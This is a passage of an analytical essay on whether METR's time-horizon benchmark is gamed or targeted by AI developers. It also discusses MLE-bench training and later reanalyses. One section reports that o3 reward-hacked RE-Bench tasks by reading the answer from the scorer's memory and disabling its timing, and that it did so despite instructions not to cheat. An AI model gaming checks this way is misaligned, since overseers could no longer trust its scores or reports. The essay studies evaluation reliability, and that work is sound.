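Their advice to company founders matters more than the dates. They urged founders to "ride the long-horizon agent exponential", to ask whether they were "obsessively improving" their agents' scaffolds, and to charge for the work their agents complete. Founders who follow this advice will make agents better at long tasks, even if they never run a METR evaluation. This redirects effort toward long tasks rather than gaming the benchmark, and it extends well beyond the few companies that train the largest models.

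The essay does not show that Sequoia invested any particular sum because of METR. The firm already backed companies that build agents, so it had good reason to favour a graph that made them look promising. Grady and Huang thanked people at OpenAI and Anthropic, including Noam Brown and Ben Mann, for reviewing drafts, so some senior people at the leading developers knew the argument, and they may well have agreed with it before they read it.

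### A denial, and the signs METR's researcher listed

In the online discussion that Cole Wyeth started about METR's graph, a commenter writing as an employee of a leading developer denied that the benchmark drives such companies. The commenter thought outsiders exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks in general, since they now have hundreds of millions of users, and ordinary people choosing a product neither know nor care about the scores. According to the commenter, the company did have reasons to care about long tasks and AI research tasks, and had said so openly, but "the METR benchmark has nothing to do with it".

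This fits OpenAI's dated goals and is useful testimony, because outsiders rarely hear how developers set priorities. But it is one person's account, and employees have an interest in denying that they chase benchmarks. The point about ordinary users also leaves out investors, business customers and prospective staff, who do read such results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public and that a company may game the measure inadvertently. For example, a team that trains on cybersecurity exercises for its own reasons could raise its model's time horizon while believing that METR has no influence on its work.

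The first sign on the METR researcher's list was companies asking METR how to make their models more agentic. Nobody has published evidence of such requests. METR is best placed to know of them, and its researcher assumed that they were not happening. But the leading developers employ many specialists in training agents and would have little reason to ask, so a lack of requests is only weak evidence in METR's favour.

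Another sign would be business customers choosing models by time horizon. The customers that OpenAI quoted when it launched GPT-6 Astra gave other reasons. Jane Street, a trading firm, cited its own coding benchmarks and tests of trading intuition. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, praised the model for separating documents from established records and exposing unsupported assumptions. OpenAI picked these quotations, so they are unlikely to be representative. Still, it makes sense that large customers test models on their own work, since a law firm would learn very little from results on METR's software tasks.

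The last sign was leaked or public roadmaps with targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. OpenAI's published goals come close, because they set dates for abilities that METR tries to measure, but they contain no target in hours. In 2025 a forum writer cited a comment in which Altman said he expected models to handle tasks lasting days in 2026. That was a prediction, not an engineering target, though as OpenAI's chief executive he can do a good deal to make it come true. In a March 2026 podcast, OpenAI's chief scientist described extending reinforcement learning from easily checked problems to longer tasks, which is direct evidence that the company trains for the ability. A roadmap would show that it also trains for METR's version of the test only if it named the benchmark.

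## What happens to scores when systems are trained for such tests

A company can raise its models' time horizon without making METR's test a stated goal, because training on similar work is enough. Researchers have openly tested whether higher scores reflect more capable models on MLE-bench, but the evidence for the time horizon is mostly indirect.

### Fourteen tasks

*How to game the METR plot* mainly complains that METR measured exactly what developers were already working on. It criticizes the 14 tasks that lasted one to four hours, the range in which the leading models' time horizons lay in 2025. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company could write similar exercises, or buy them from a data vendor, and train its models on them.

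Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much a few tasks could affect a score. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none of the six lasting two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. METR's fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons. If so, caution in that one field lowered the model's score on a general measure of autonomy.

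Small differences in average score also correspond to large differences in time horizon. The table lists the average scores that a commenter on the essay quoted, METR's original horizon estimates, and its estimates after it revised the suite in January 2026.

| Model | Average score | Original horizon | Horizon on the revised suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 66% | 1 h 32 min | 2 h 1 min |
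| GPT-5 | 70% | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |

In the original figures, nine extra percentage points more than tripled the horizon because METR's tasks range in length from about a second to more than 20 hours, or roughly 16 doublings. If the tasks were evenly spaced across those doublings and a model solved everything shorter than its horizon and nothing longer, each extra point would add 0.16 of a doubling, lengthening the horizon by about 12%. The actual increases were close to this, at about 10% per point between o3 and GPT-5 and 16% between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

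If all tasks counted equally, one point was fewer than two tasks in the original suite of 170. A model that learned to solve seven more of the 14 would therefore gain about four points, and at the rates above, its horizon would rise by 50% to 85%. METR's error bars allow for this kind of sensitivity, and the wide interval for Opus 4.5 easily includes GPT-5's estimate.

Results also changed when METR revised its test suite. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had human completion times for only five of those 31. Although neither model had changed, Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 2.1 times to 1.5 times.

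### What METR's researchers replied

A METR employee who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks was among the measure's biggest problems. Another employee, writing in a personal capacity, rejected the essay's further suggestion that the logistic curve produces exponential growth almost automatically. This employee replaced the curve with a deliberately crude straight line, and the horizons still grew exponentially. The employee attributed this to tasks being spread roughly evenly across doublings in length while models' raw scores rise at a fairly steady rate.

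The commenter who supplied the average scores raised a different objection that this answer doesn't address. If a steady rise in scores turns into exponential growth because of how METR spaced its tasks, doubling the horizon may not double anything people care about. The METR author partly agreed, and guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up work by only about 1.2 times on tasks much longer than the horizon. But the spacing alone could not make the measure work, because longer tasks also have to be harder for the models. In METR's software suite, they mostly are.

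Two later reanalyses support the trend more strongly than they support the individual figures. In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, but they found that repeated runs add less information than they appear to. If each run were independent, a model's runs on a task would all agree about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time. Running the same 14 tasks more often would therefore have done little to make the 2025 figures more reliable.

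*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) examined errors in the times humans took to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

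A company that trained for METR's tasks could thus move its point on the graph substantially. Changing the overall trend would require several companies to do this, by increasing amounts, over several years.

### Public and private tasks

About 15% of METR's task suite is public, so METR can look directly for gaming by developers who train on those tasks. Their models should do worse when METR leaves the public tasks out. METR (2026) made this comparison in a note on its modelling assumptions and found that most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, some upwards and some downwards.

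Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on a task that involves training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, and from 25% to 100% and 50% to 100% on two others.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the scores looked legitimate, since Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other optimisation problems. Comparing scores with and without the public tasks can't show whether METR was right, because all five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public. Leaving them out removes a whole type of work, so the score of a model that is good at that work would fall too. The comparison would also miss a developer that trained on close imitations of the private tasks,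 as *How to game the METR plot* described.

### Systems built for MLE-bench

Academic and company researchers have hill-climbed on MLE-bench in public, so its record is clearer. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, treated an agent as a search through possible solutions. The agent writes a program, scores it on data set aside for validation, and drafts, debugs or improves further versions. The researchers varied the editing steps and the rule for choosing which version to work on next. Their best combination raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%.

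They also measured how much choosing entries by validation score lowered the agents' medal rates. An agent that tries many programs and keeps the one with the best validation score will sometimes keep one that scored well by luck. If the agents had been able to choose their final entry by its score on the hidden test data, their medal rates would have been 9 to 13 points higher. This is Goodhart's law within a single run. The agent loses medals because MLE-bench scores the final entry on data that the agent can't see.

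In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Kaggle tasks from MLE-bench. Ordinary reinforcement learning favoured programs that finished quickly, because they returned rewards sooner, so the researchers gave more weight to slow but successful attempts. They also gave partial credit to programs that loaded the data or trained a model before failing. After training, the small model outperformed the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working in agent scaffolds, by an average of 22% across 12 tasks.

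A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the competitions that Yang and colleagues then used to compare it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such practice. Its better results there did not make it a better engineer in general. The comparison shows that a developer can get a high score on known tasks with fairly few resources, and that such a score is weak evidence of how well the model does other work.

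In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on nine machine-learning tasks and evaluated it on those and others. Training improved its performance on both sets, and the trained model beat an agent built on DeepSeek-R1, which is almost a hundred times larger. The new tasks were also machine-learning problems of a similar form, so the result is evidence of transfer only to similar work. But similar work is what matters for AI R&D automation, and in this case training for the test seems to have made the system better at the capability the test was meant to warn about.

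By 2026 general models had overtaken these specialised systems, with medal rates of about two-thirds or more in MiniMax's comparison. Improvements in the models' general ability can explain most of that rise, and nobody outside the companies knows how many Kaggle-style tasks their training included.

### When a model cheats

Reward hacking can raise a score even when the developer has no interest in the benchmark. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, METR, 2025) describes many cases. OpenAI's o3 tried to exploit the scoring in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30.4%), including all 21 runs of one task. The rate was 0.7% on HCAST, the larger set of software tasks that supplies most of the time-horizon suite.

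In one RE-Bench task, the model has to speed up a small program that runs on a graphics chip. In one run, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled the step that let the scorer time it properly. Von Arx and colleagues thought such hacking was more common on RE-Bench because its tasks let the model see the whole scoring function. o3 had not simply misunderstood the task, since it answered no ten times out of ten when they described a case to it and asked whether the behaviour fitted the user's intentions. Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference.

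AI developers have little reason to want models that cheat on tests. Customers dislike software that only appears to work, and METR counts the hacks it detects as failures, so cheating doesn't raise a model's published time horizon unless reviewers miss it. METR also changed or removed some easily hacked tasks when it revised its test suite.

A company's pursuit of higher scores can still encourage its model to cheat. Suppose a team runs RE-Bench after every change to its training and keeps the changes that raise the score. Unless someone reads the runs, the team will keep changes that make the model better at cheating along with those that make it better at research. A developer that used dangerous-capability benchmarks as training targets could therefore end up with a model and a score that are both less trustworthy.

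### Results on new tasks

Scores kept rising when METR introduced tasks that developers had not seen, which suggests that gaming did not produce most of the rise in time horizons. On the harder suite of November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, and growth was at least as fast as the long-run trend. The models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

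METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a single model that autumn. Evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, METR judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at work that a computer can check. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task named after a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

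These results make crude gaming an unlikely explanation, since memorised answers would not help with new tasks. They are less informative about whether developers trained on similar tasks, because METR's new automatically graded tasks still resemble developers' training environments. In METR's note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa argued that anything a computer can grade can become a training environment, so a benchmark would need more realistic tasks than those developers train on to avoid overstating models' abilities.

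### Work that is hard to grade

Tasks that need human judgement are a better check, because developers find them harder to train on. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers rated none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models have improved even at evaluation design. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

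Models do much better at choosing experiments, which also takes judgement. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), models and 24 human experts decided which experiments to run on eight open-ended research problems, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each problem. A computer can measure the results of these decisions, whereas the quality of a new evaluation depends on how good other researchers find it. Models therefore seem to struggle with work that lacks a clear score more than with research in general.

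The same gap appears in software when people review the finished product. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of the submissions METR reviewed was ready to merge. Even the code that passed had problems such as missing documentation and thin test coverage. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix such code, about a third of the time needed to do the job from scratch. The model is now old and the sample was small, so the gap between passing tests and producing usable work matters more than the exact figures.

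In more recent data from OpenAI's own researchers, its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. A 50% horizon on that work would be around two to four hours, compared with up to 27 hours for public models on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam calculated a larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At 80% reliability, horizons projected from a general capability index were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those ratios compare company data with a projection rather than METR's measurements, so they probably exaggerate the gap between METR's tests and real work.

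The improvement is still substantial. With the slope of 0.7 used earlier to illustrate METR's formula, a rise from 23% to 46% means the time horizon doubled about one and a half times in seven months, or about once every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tasks but faster than METR's original seven-month trend. The calculation assumes that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents a similar mix of tasks in both months, and Naam found slower growth at 80% reliability between June and October. Even so, if the benchmark gains were purely inflation, the success rate on tasks that OpenAI's staff needed done would not have doubled.

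### Growth before and after the graph

The speed-up among 2024 models came before METR published its graph in March 2025, so the graph can't have started it. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised figures, also dates the faster growth from 2024.

Other measures changed at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several growth curves on four measures by how well each curve predicted later results. Progress sped up on three of them: METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's composite index of general capability, and an index built from mathematics tests. For all three, the best description was one line for ordinary models and another, rising two to three times as fast, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

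Reasoning models reached the public in September 2024, and developers had decided to build them well before that. Nobody would train a model on competition mathematics to improve its place on METR's graph, yet the mathematics index accelerated too. Reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check explains both accelerations much better than an effort to improve on that graph. Progress on the fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their training on such conditions, though it had only a year of earlier data for comparison.

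There was no obvious jump in the first months after publication either. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt reported much slower progress, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

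In Greenblatt's figures, growth was somewhat faster after the graph appeared than before it. But Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models, which would leave almost no change to explain. METR's revised suite gave 89 days for all models since 2024, and the November 2026 figure was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Because the suites differ, these numbers can't show that growth slowed, but they give no sign of a second acceleration.

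An effect of the graph could also take longer to appear. A company that changed its plans in the spring of 2025 might not have released a model trained under them until late that year. *TasteVal* shows that models' skill at choosing experiments began to improve faster in December 2025, with GPT-5.2, both in absolute terms and relative to their general capability. A critic would expect this timing if attention to AI research abilities had changed what developers trained, but we would also expect it from OpenAI's own goal of building an AI research intern. Distinguishing these explanations would require records of what the companies chose to train on in 2025 and why, which they have not published.
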